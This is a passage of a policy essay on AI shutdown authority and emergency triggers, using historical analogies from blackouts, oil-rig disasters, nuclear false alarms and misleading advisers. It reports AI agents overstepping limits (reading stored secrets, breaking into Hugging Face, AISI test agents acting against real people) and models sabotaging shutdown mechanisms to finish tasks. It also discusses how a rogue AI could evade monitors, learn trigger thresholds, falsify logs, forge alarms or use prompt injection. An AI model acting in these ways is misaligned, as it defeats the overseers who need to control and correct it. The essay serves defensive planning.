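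On 14 August 2003, operators in northern Ohio did not use their authority to disconnect customers. Several high-voltage lines failed there after sagging into trees, and the local utility's alarm software had stopped working, so its staff did not realise how serious the problem was. A joint American and Canadian task force found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before a crucial line failed at 4:06 pm could have prevented the wider blackout, which cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand and left some 50 million people without power.

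The operators had the authority but did not know they needed to use it. Fear of blame can also keep people from using their authority, so the task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. An engineer who stops an expensive AI training run in good faith would need the same protection.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, the managers of two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were slow to stop pumping oil. Both platforms sent oil to shore through a pipeline connected to Piper's, and oil flowed back through Piper's broken pipes and fed the fire, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that both managers were ill-prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. Claymore's manager kept producing for about an hour while consulting company staff onshore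 and hoping that Piper's crew would control the fire.

A cloud company whose machines were helping a rogue AI would be in much the same position as Claymore. Its own equipment would seem to be working normally, stopping would cost money, and the evidence of danger would be elsewhere. Its standing instructions should therefore cover warnings from other companies as well as its own alarms.

### Who may stop an escalator, a chemical plant or a train

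Perez compares three older technologies and finds that fewer people are allowed to order a stop as stopping becomes more dangerous. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button. The danger is visible and stopping is usually safe, so the main task is to get people to use the button. After a fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

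A chemical plant is different because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators must shut the plant down in a set order. Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee can recommend a shutdown, but the power to order one belongs to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. The state adopted this arrangement after a 2012 refinery fire.

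On a modern train, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to a place where people can get off safely. This rule is sensible, but it failed at Holland Park in London in 2013. Passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. People who raise an alarm need to hear that somebody is dealing with it, or they may do something more dangerous.

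Railways also developed a good rule for what to do when no signal comes. Crews used to warn approaching trains by clipping small explosive charges to the rails. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who heard one go off had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. OpenAI's rule of stopping when in doubt works the same way.

AI shutdowns range from ending one test, which disrupts little, to disconnecting a cloud region, which disrupts many customers who depend on equipment they cannot see. For the larger shutdowns, it makes sense to let anyone raise the alarm but only a few people act on it, provided someone is always on duty to receive the warning.

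### OpenAI's plans and Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers

OpenAI currently uses an AI monitor that reads its models' chain of thought (the notes they write while working through a problem) and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not need a human to act first.

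Staff now have 30 minutes to check an alert, which is short by human standards. At their average speed, the agents that read 956 secrets in five and a half hours on 19 July would still have read about 87 in that time.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although a monitor that catches an attack is easier to build after studying that attack. An earlier alert also might not have helped. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified suspicious agents but let the test continue, which is a strong argument for ending some runs automatically.

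Detection is the weak point. When Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These results show that a developer could not rely on such a trigger alone, though they don't measure how often the monitor would miss an ordinary problem, because the attacks were designed to be especially difficult. Perez adds that researchers in the field consider readable reasoning fragile evidence that may disappear.

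Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit breakers mainly for accidental failures. A hostile AI would adapt to whatever the responders did, so he wants people to choose each step against it deliberately.

His argument is persuasive for large measures but less so for the first few minutes. People may not yet know whether an agent is hostile, but taking away its credentials does little harm in either case. An automatic stop could do that while people investigated. However, a failed stop could alert a hostile AI and lead it to hide, which is a reason to cut off every known copy of the agent at once.

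Gruetzemacher also suggests that infrastructure operators might need a protocol for defaulting to the most severe shutdown when they cannot coordinate with one another or receive other instructions. This resembles the Soviet dead hand. A storm, or an attacker who wants a blackout, could trigger the shutdown by cutting communications. Eisenhower's instructions on retaliation were safer in this respect because commanders who lost communications also had to confirm the attack before retaliating. An AI protocol should at least require independent evidence of an emergency as well as a loss of communications.

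### False trips, cascades and an AI that learns the trigger

Automatic triggers can cause many needless stops. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 AI runs a day, and on average one run in 100,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly stops one harmless run in 1,000. It would stop about ten harmless runs a day but catch a dangerous one only about every 11 days, so fewer than one stop in 100 would be justified.

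If a second monitor with the same error rates had to agree before a run was stopped, and the two made their mistakes independently, they would stop a harmless run about once every 100 days and still catch 81 per cent of the dangerous ones. Roughly nine stops in ten would be justified. Nuclear reactors use the same principle, requiring several sensors to agree before an automatic shutdown. This works only if the sensors are separate, so two AI monitors reading the same falsified log would be little better than one.

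People also switch off triggers that cause trouble. On Piper Alpha, staff had set the fire pumps to manual start because divers were in the water and the intakes could have sucked them in. After the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Developers may likewise switch off an AI monitor if they see several valuable runs end for no reason. Requiring a second person's approval to disable it would help.

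The 2003 blackout shows how one automatic stop can set off others. The line that failed at 4:06 pm was carrying far too much current, and its protective equipment wrongly detected a short circuit and disconnected it. The current moved to other lines, where the equipment protecting them did the same, and together these disconnections brought down the grid. AI services that depend on one another could fail in a similar way if each shut down when a service it relied on stopped responding. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how much each trigger can disconnect and by giving essential services a backup that does not need AI.

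Shutting down a machine can also be dangerous, even when people follow their instructions. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and left its engine off, as railway instructions directed. Perez explains that the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Whoever writes a standing instruction to switch off an AI system should first find out what else depends on that system for safety.

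The objection particular to AI is that the system might learn what sets off the trigger. Even human traders did this in January 2016, when China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders who feared being unable to sell rushed to do so before the market hit the limit, and the government suspended the breaker within a week.

A capable AI might stay just below a trigger's threshold or disable the trigger. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. These tests were artificial, and the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent in a set of more realistic scenarios. Even so, nobody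 should rely on a trigger that works only if the AI cooperates.

The best reply is to put the trigger where the AI cannot change it. A model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out, and that software can block it once someone has cancelled the agent's credentials or cut its connection. Operators can also measure things that are hard for an agent to disguise, such as the amount of data leaving a building, and change the limits without telling the model. Gruetzemacher adds that a damaged circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected.

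This last rule would let an attacker stop a useful AI by damaging the breaker. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it because it had accidentally stopped the plant. Protection against tampering is worth an unwanted stop during a test run, but it may not be worth one in a hospital's AI system unless the hospital has a backup.

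The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, whose work Perez discusses, suggests building the trigger into the AI itself by giving it the main goal of being switched off. A system too weak to achieve this would do its assigned work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. The idea depends on developers then declining to build something stronger.

### Which measures to delegate

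A little arithmetic helps separate the decisions that can safely be made in advance from those that cannot. Suppose staff need *t* minutes to reach a leader, who will then recognise whether the alarm is real. During those minutes, an immediate stop prevents *g* units of harm a minute if the emergency is real and causes *c* units a minute if it isn't. With *p* as the chance that the emergency is real, acting at once is better when *pgt* is greater than (1 − *p*)*ct*, or

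*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

If the leader can fully undo a stop, staff should make the same decision whether reaching the leader would take two minutes or two hours. If the emergency would do harm 99 times as fast as the stop, staff should act on a 1 per cent chance that the emergency is real.

Some measures also do harm that nobody can undo, such as the deaths of patients in a blackout. Call this *K*. Acting at once is then better when

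*pgt* > (1 − *p*)(*ct* + *K*).

If *g* is 99, *c* is 1 and *K* is 2,940, staff who could reach the leader in 30 minutes should wait unless the chance of a real emergency is above 50 per cent. If reaching the leader would take five hours, the threshold falls to about 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that governments should spend money on reliable ways of reaching leaders before they delegate authority over irreversible measures, because quick contact removes most of the case for delegation.

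The table applies this to the measures discussed earlier.

| Measure | Automatic trigger | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a test run or cancelling an agent's credentials | Yes | Any trained responder on duty |
| Withdrawing a model from users | For slowing or restricting it; complete withdrawal needs a person | The developer's duty manager |
| Disconnecting AI machines in a data centre | For cutting outside connections, if separate sensors agree | The operator's duty manager, for named machines |
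| Segmenting networks | Only to isolate a company's own network | Each network's operator, within that network |
| Cutting a region's electricity | Only existing protections for the grid | Grid operators, only to save the grid |
| Shutting down the internet or using an electromagnetic pulse | No | No |

Grid operators need no new authority to shed load when an AI attack destabilises the grid, because their existing authority applies whatever the cause of the overload. Letting them black out a city to cut off an AI's power would be a very different permission. They have no special knowledge of AI, and data centres with generators would keep running while buildings without them lost power.

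For the measures in the last row, a country needs a clear line of succession so that someone with full authority can always be reached. Even a clear line of succession can go wrong. According to notes from a March 1964 White House meeting on the nuclear instructions, the power would pass to the Defense Secretary if commanders could reach neither the president nor the vice president. But the United States had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

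## How decision-makers would know, and how they could be deceived

An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system will rarely see the evidence first-hand. It arrives as an alert, a briefing or a phone call, so the decision depends on information integrity, meaning how true and complete the information is and whether it comes from the source it claims. In a rogue AI emergency, the officials in charge might not know at first that an AI was the cause.

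### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues built an exercise around that uncertainty. They ran the same two-hour scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a new group each time. The participants played Principals Committee members and advised the president on how to respond, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

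In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

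Attribution, or working out who or what caused an attack, dominated all four runs. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also discourage China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while also asking for its close cooperation.

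Blaming the wrong party for an attack could be worse than blaming no one. A hostile AI that planted evidence of Chinese involvement might turn the United States and China, the two countries best able to contain it, against each other. A government could also launch an attack itself and blame an escaped model.

Players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials need to know much less about who is responsible to isolate a data centre than to order a military response. They have to know where the AI is running, but can find out later who built it and whether anyone directed it.

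The players disagreed or were unsure about much of the rest. Because they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive and disruptive measures. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do it. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Once players knew they faced an AI, every group wanted to attack it, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse.

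The exercise had no comparison group, and most of the players were analysts rather than people who had held these jobs. It is good evidence of what informed people would ask for in such a crisis, but little evidence of how fast they would get it, because the scenario told players who the culprit was after a week. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed four days after the public disclosure to realize they were investigating the same attack, even though neither was trying to hide it from the other.

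### Who holds the evidence

A rogue AI's developer usually has the best evidence about it, because the developer has the logs of what the model did and the weights needed to test it again. But the developer also has a conflict of interest because it may be at fault, so it has reasons to understate an incident or to wait until it is certain before reporting it.

Outside victims have fewer reasons to play down an attack, but they see its effects rather than its cause. Hugging Face, for instance, could not tell which model had broken in. Cloud companies know who is paying for a machine and how much data leaves it, but they often don't know what the machine is doing.

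Players in a RAND exercise noted that officials would have little ability to observe a rogue AI's behaviour themselves and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. Most of the people who could interpret that information work for AI companies.

A government is not always a neutral judge either. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start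 of October. Ministers would naturally turn to AISI for advice in an emergency, but in this case AISI was running the agents itself.

Public funding can create a similar conflict. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed. Players in all three sessions also struggled to say when a series of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis rather than a routine problem.

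One remedy would be to copy an AI system's logs, as it writes them, to storage that neither the developer's staff nor its agents can alter. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve its records after receiving an order, which is too late if an agent has already falsified them. But these logs contain users' private conversations and trade secrets, so the store would be a tempting target. An independent body could hold encrypted copies and open them only after an incident.

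Even complete logs are becoming less informative, including to the AI monitors that developers use to read them. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models show a weakening in many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model, some faster than AISI expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, similarly concludes from the summer's incidents that developers moved quickly to lock their systems down, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

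This affects investigations as well as alarms, since investigators need the same records to explain an incident afterwards. It also means officials should give less weight to a monitor's report that it found nothing. Such a report never proved that a model was behaving, and it is weaker evidence now than it was a year ago.

### How officers rejected false missile warnings

Military officers have faced convincing but false alarms before. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that collects warnings of attack, showed a mass of incoming Soviet missiles. Data simulating an attack had somehow passed from a software test into the live display.

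Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars detected none. By Brown's account, officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

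Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, and other records are less comforting. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote in a memoir that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was recalling what Brzezinski had told him, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the passage.

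The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more, to a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and nothing unusual appeared on the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later.

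Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and several command centres above him would also have assessed the alarm, so the popular claim that he alone saved the world is exaggerated. He still judged correctly under great pressure. The Soviet Union apparently started using another satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that one reflection could not cause a false alarm on both.

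In these cases people had a second source of information that did not depend on the first. A little arithmetic shows how much that is worth. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a real emergency, and an alarm goes off in 90 per cent of real emergencies but also in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is wrong. After one alarm, the chance that the emergency is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15 per cent.

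If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also sounds, the chance rises from 15 per cent to 77 per cent, and if it stays silent, the chance falls to 2 per cent. By the thresholds worked out earlier, a 15 per cent chance could justify pausing a model but would rarely justify a blackout, so a quick check of the second sensor could be enough to decide what to do.

For an AI emergency, the second source could be a utility's electricity meter, which shows how heavily a building's computers are being used, or an internet carrier's count of the data leaving the building. Neither relies on the developer's logs. But recognizing a rogue AI from such data is harder than using radar to tell whether a missile is there, because a meter shows activity, not intent, and an escaping model might look much like an ordinary training run.

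Petrov's reasoning would also be harder to copy. He had a fair idea of how the United States would begin a nuclear war, so a small, odd event reassured him. Nobody knows how a rogue AI would begin, and the start might look like a small, odd event. In 2026, the first warning at OpenAI was some suspicious scanning.

Having the right data doesn't guarantee that people will use it. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents began inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD that should have reported zero missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs what followed. At 2:25 am, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 bomber crews received the order to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, because none of its sensors had detected anything. Yet at 2:49 an officer in the Pentagon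 escalated the alarm to a more senior conference call. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The call ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

The same fault recurred three days later. By then everybody knew the system was producing errors, but Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

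*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little if the human is following a checklist. During the false alarms, officers gave a lot of weight to the warning display even though they could see satellite and radar data that contradicted it. If an elaborate AI system had produced the assessment, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached it. The essay suggests that a checklist might have included an option to say that the equipment can't be trusted. An AI emergency plan should include that option and name the person whose all-clear ends the alert.

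### Impersonation, false alarms and false reassurance

The missile warnings were accidents, but in a rogue AI emergency someone might be trying to mislead decision-makers. Faking a voice on a phone call would be an obvious way to begin.

In mid-June 2025, somebody set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that the impostor used AI-generated voice and text to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The State Department told its embassies about the impostor on 3 July and warned that other officials might be targets of the same impersonator, according to Fortune (2025). In May, the FBI had warned of a campaign that used text and AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American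 officials.

Other impostors have succeeded. In February 2025, callers who sounded like Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send them nearly €1 million. A year earlier, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. These were frauds for money, and a government crisis team should be harder to fool than one employee. But the Arup case shows that seeing familiar faces on a group call does not prove who is on it.

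A competitor, a foreign government, or an AI trying to get rid of the systems hunting it might forge an alarm to provoke a needless shutdown. Presenting real scanning or a real jailbreak as something worse could be enough. After the alarms of June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its operators.

False reassurance could prevent a necessary shutdown. It might be a falsified log that shows nothing wrong, or a forged message from the developer's security chief saying that the problem is under control. This would be easier to get away with than a false alarm, which would prompt people to look for more evidence.

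In the arithmetic above, a silent second sensor cut the chance of a real emergency from 15 per cent to 2 per cent. If an AI can keep that sensor silent whenever the emergency is real, its silence is almost no evidence against an emergency, and the chance is about 16 per cent. An official who didn't know about the tampering would still believe it was 2 per cent.

The burden of proof should depend on the measure. Keeping a model paused does little harm, so officials should not accept an all-clear without verified evidence. They should order a regional blackout only if they have verified evidence of the threat.

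### AI persuasion and AI advice

A rogue AI might also argue its case openly, or through an assistant that officials already use. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a study published in *Science* that AISI helped carry out, tested how well AI models change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British participants each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues.

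Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, or things that looked like them. In a check of 466,769 of the models' claims, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

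The result is worrying for emergencies, even though shifting a stranger's view on a political issue is much easier than talking a cabinet secretary out of a shutdown while colleagues listen. An official with ten minutes to decide cannot check a stream of specific claims, and the models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026.

An AI adviser can give bad advice without being hostile. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way. The crises were text-based games in which nobody could die, so the models' choices may not carry over to real advice. The study also had no human players, so it doesn't show how many leaders would have followed such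 recommendations.

A better test would give experienced officials an AI adviser and secretly vary its reliability. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes crisis games that CSIS ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and CSIS varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. The same method could show whether officials notice when an AI summary leaves out a crucial log entry.

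Decision-makers should be at least as suspicious of an AI adviser's summaries as of its recommendations, because they can argue with a recommendation but don't see what a summary omits. A hostile AI could also write instructions into its own logs to try to make the adviser follow them, an attack called prompt injection. If the adviser and the suspected AI belong to the same family of models, they may also share the same faults.

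Giving up AI tools altogether would hamper the response. Hugging Face's staff relied on them in July, and some players in every run of RAND's exercise thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI. A reasonable compromise is to let AI search the evidence, then have people read the original records the decision depends on. Whoever prepares a briefing should also mark the parts an AI wrote.

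### Checks and how long they take

Officials can defend against most of these tricks, but every check takes time. The table gives rough estimates of how long each check takes a team that has prepared and practised.

| Check | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a code from a printed card | Under a minute | Somebody could steal the code or force its owner to reveal it |
| Hanging up and calling back on a number from a printed list | 2 to 5 minutes | Fails if the attacker controls the phone network |
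| Switching to a separate line or radio | 1 to 5 minutes | Impossible to improvise during the emergency |
| Getting a reading from a utility or internet carrier | 5 to 15 minutes | Shows activity, not intent |
| Having people read the key original records | 10 to 30 minutes | The records themselves may be false |
| Asking a second team with its own data | 30 minutes to several hours | Takes days if the team has no access beforehand |

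Codes and call-backs confirm who is speaking, and would probably have exposed the false Rubio at once. They can't confirm that what the speaker says is true, because an honest official with the correct code can unknowingly pass on a forged log. The codes also have to stay off any network the AI might reach, since the agents at OpenAI read stored keys and passwords.

Separate channels matter most if the AI has spread. Players in one run of RAND's exercise pointed out that a rogue AI like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system that governments could use to prevent or contain a conflict. Rivals can also agree on messages beforehand, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in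 1976 for urgent warnings about nuclear incidents. The National Security Archive has published that agreement. RAND's players wanted a similar back channel to China in case of a rogue AI.

Review by a second team is the strongest check but also the slowest. METR's review at OpenAI, for example, took six days. To be useful within the hour, a second team would need its own copy of the logs, people on call and practice with the developer's systems. It should also start from the raw data rather than the first team's summary, or it may repeat the first team's mistake.

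Officials can save time by running the checks at the same time. A one-minute code, a five-minute call-back, a 15-minute meter reading and a 30-minute review by a second team would take 51 minutes one after another, but 30 if different people started them at once. Staff can pause the model in the first minute, then use the results of the checks to decide whether it stays off.

Even a short check, such as a five-minute call-back, would give the agents time to read about 14 more secrets at their average speed on 19 July. That delay is worth accepting to avoid blacking out a city on a forged order, but not to avoid suspending a test on a fake message, which would lose only a few hours of research. An attacker could also jam the phones so that no check ever finished. Every check therefore needs a time limit and, like the votes on extending a shutdown, a default for each measure if time runs out.

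## How advisers have misled leaders in past crises

Advisers can mislead a leader even when nobody doubts their identity, and leaders have gone to war on bad advice from people they knew well. Records show much of who knew what in three such decisions: Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia in 1914, the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and the American air strikes on North Vietnam in August 1964.

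Advisers can mislead a leader by lying, by withholding a fact that would change the decision, or by framing true facts so that one choice looks better than it is. They can also leave out choices the leader might have preferred, hide disagreements among themselves, or invent a deadline that rushes a leader who has time to check. Apart from lying, advisers can do most of these things in good faith, which makes them harder to notice and to prove.

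### The battle that never happened, July 1914

On 27 July 1914, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, asked Emperor Franz Joseph to sign a declaration of war against Serbia. Serbia had accepted most of the ultimatum Austria-Hungary issued after the murder of the heir to its throne, but Berchtold called the contents of its reply "entirely worthless". He warned that Russia, France and Britain might try again for a peaceful settlement unless Austria-Hungary declared war. He also said that Serbian troops on Danube steamers had fired on Austro-Hungarian soldiers near Temes-Kubin the day before, starting a substantial skirmish. *The declaration of war*, an online history, recounts that the emperor signed that day, believing that Serbia had attacked.

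There had been no skirmish. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, found that the local division had recorded only a few stray shots, some of them fired at Austro-Hungarian steamers without causing damage. The report seemed to come from a corps in Budapest that was not stationed in the area. The General Staff passed it to Berchtold before checking it. When staff officers later asked the corps responsible for that stretch of the river, it knew nothing of any fighting.

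Berchtold learned this by the end of 27 July. He removed the passage from the declaration, which went to Serbia on 28 July, but did not tell the emperor until 29 July. In the meantime, Franz Joseph telegraphed the king of Romania that Serbia had provoked a military engagement. Berchtold told the British ambassador that the Serbs had already opened fire.

Historians disagree about whether the original report was an honest mistake. Rauchensteiner suspects that somebody commissioned it and later destroyed it, because archivists found neither the telegram nor any record of it in the registers. One military historian claimed to have seen the telegram, and a member of the team that wrote the official history said the news came by telephone. The missing telegram is weak evidence of a plot, because an army busy mobilising could have lost it. The motive for inventing an attack is more persuasive,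 since Italy and Romania were unlikely to help unless Serbia looked like the aggressor.

The evidence that Berchtold withheld the correction is better. He probably lied to the ambassador too, although he could have pointed to a report of a minor clash elsewhere, at Gradište, which he mentioned to the emperor on 29 July.

Berchtold himself pushed for an early declaration of war. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the General Staff, recalled in his memoirs that he had wanted to wait until around 12 August, when the army would be ready to attack, but Berchtold answered that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long. Berchtold openly gave the emperor this reason for haste. Franz Joseph had already approved the ultimatum and might have signed the declaration without any report of a skirmish, so the false report may have mattered most in persuading other governments and his own subjects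 that the war was defensive.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan within two weeks. The invaders had 826 ground troops, while Castro had an army of 32,000 and at least 200,000 militia. The Chiefs expected the landing to succeed, but thought the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rose up or substantial reinforcements arrived.

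The Chiefs also noted that the troops had no training in landing from boats and that the supply arrangements would fail against moderate, determined resistance. They based their opinion of how well the exiles would fight on second- and third-hand reports. They still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

David Gray, the general whose staff prepared the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that by "fair" he had meant about a 30 per cent chance. A reader could easily have taken the word to mean better than even. On 8 February, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote to the president that the Defense Department and the CIA were "quite enthusiastic" about the invasion.

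CIA planners gave a still more hopeful figure by choosing what to measure. At a briefing on 30 January, they rated the likelihood of success "very high", according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation. But they were talking about the chance of holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government, not the chance of overthrowing Castro. Suppose, with invented figures, that the exiles had an 80 per cent chance of holding the beach and, if they held it, a 35 per cent chance of bringing Castro down. The chance of overall success would be

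0.8 × 0.35 = 28 per cent.

An adviser who mentioned only the 80 per cent would be telling the truth and still badly misleading the president.

Support inside Cuba was crucial to the second stage. According to the case study *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, had decided by mid-November 1960 to place "only minor reliance" on any resistance force. Yet the planning paper *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba* (1961), dated 16 March, estimated that a quarter of Cubans would actively support the invaders once they had a foothold. Bissell could have believed both, because people who would not rise up beforehand might still join a winning side. But the Chiefs had said that success depended on either an uprising or reinforcements, and Kennedy did not want to send American troops as the reinforcements.

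More serious doubts inside the CIA seem never to have reached Kennedy. In November 1960, a CIA task force preparing to brief him as president-elect wrote that even 3,000 men could not secure a beach and an airstrip unless the Pentagon took part. Historians have found no record that anyone told him this. About a week before the landing, the two men in charge of detailed planning, Jacob Esterline and Jack Hawkins, told Bissell that the landing would fail and tried to resign. Bissell persuaded them to stay, and there is no sign that he passed on their warning.

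The plan had also changed since the Chiefs called its chances fair. They had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, where the invaders could retreat to nearby mountains and join guerrillas. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles from those mountains across swamp and jungle. The invaders no longer had an escape route, but the president's circle went on believing they did. His aide Arthur Schlesinger later admitted that they had not fully grasped the distance.

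Kennedy's advisers looked more united on the Bay of Pigs invasion than they were. When officials from the State and Defense departments, the White House and the CIA met on 7 February 1961, nobody questioned whether the plan was sound, but they raised several doubts and could not agree on what to recommend, according to the A-Mark Foundation. Arthur Schlesinger wrote memos against the invasion but later reproached himself for staying so quiet in meetings.

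About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100.

Historians still disagree about whether the CIA's leaders deceived Kennedy or themselves about the Bay of Pigs invasion. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, wrote in private notes that he had expected the president to approve whatever was needed once the invasion was under way. If so, he let Kennedy choose a small operation without American troops while counting on a larger one. Some planners may also have hoped that Castro would already be dead. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive describes a plot with the Mafia, paid for from the invasion budget, to assassinate him beforehand. Defenders of the CIA blame Kennedy for cancelling air strikes that the plan depended on.

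The Joint Chiefs protected themselves with their wording when they advised President Kennedy on the Bay of Pigs invasion. In a later account published by the College of Wooster, their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, stressed that they had never explicitly said the invasion would succeed. That is accurate, but Kennedy needed to hear that they thought it would probably fail before he decided whether to go ahead.

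### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

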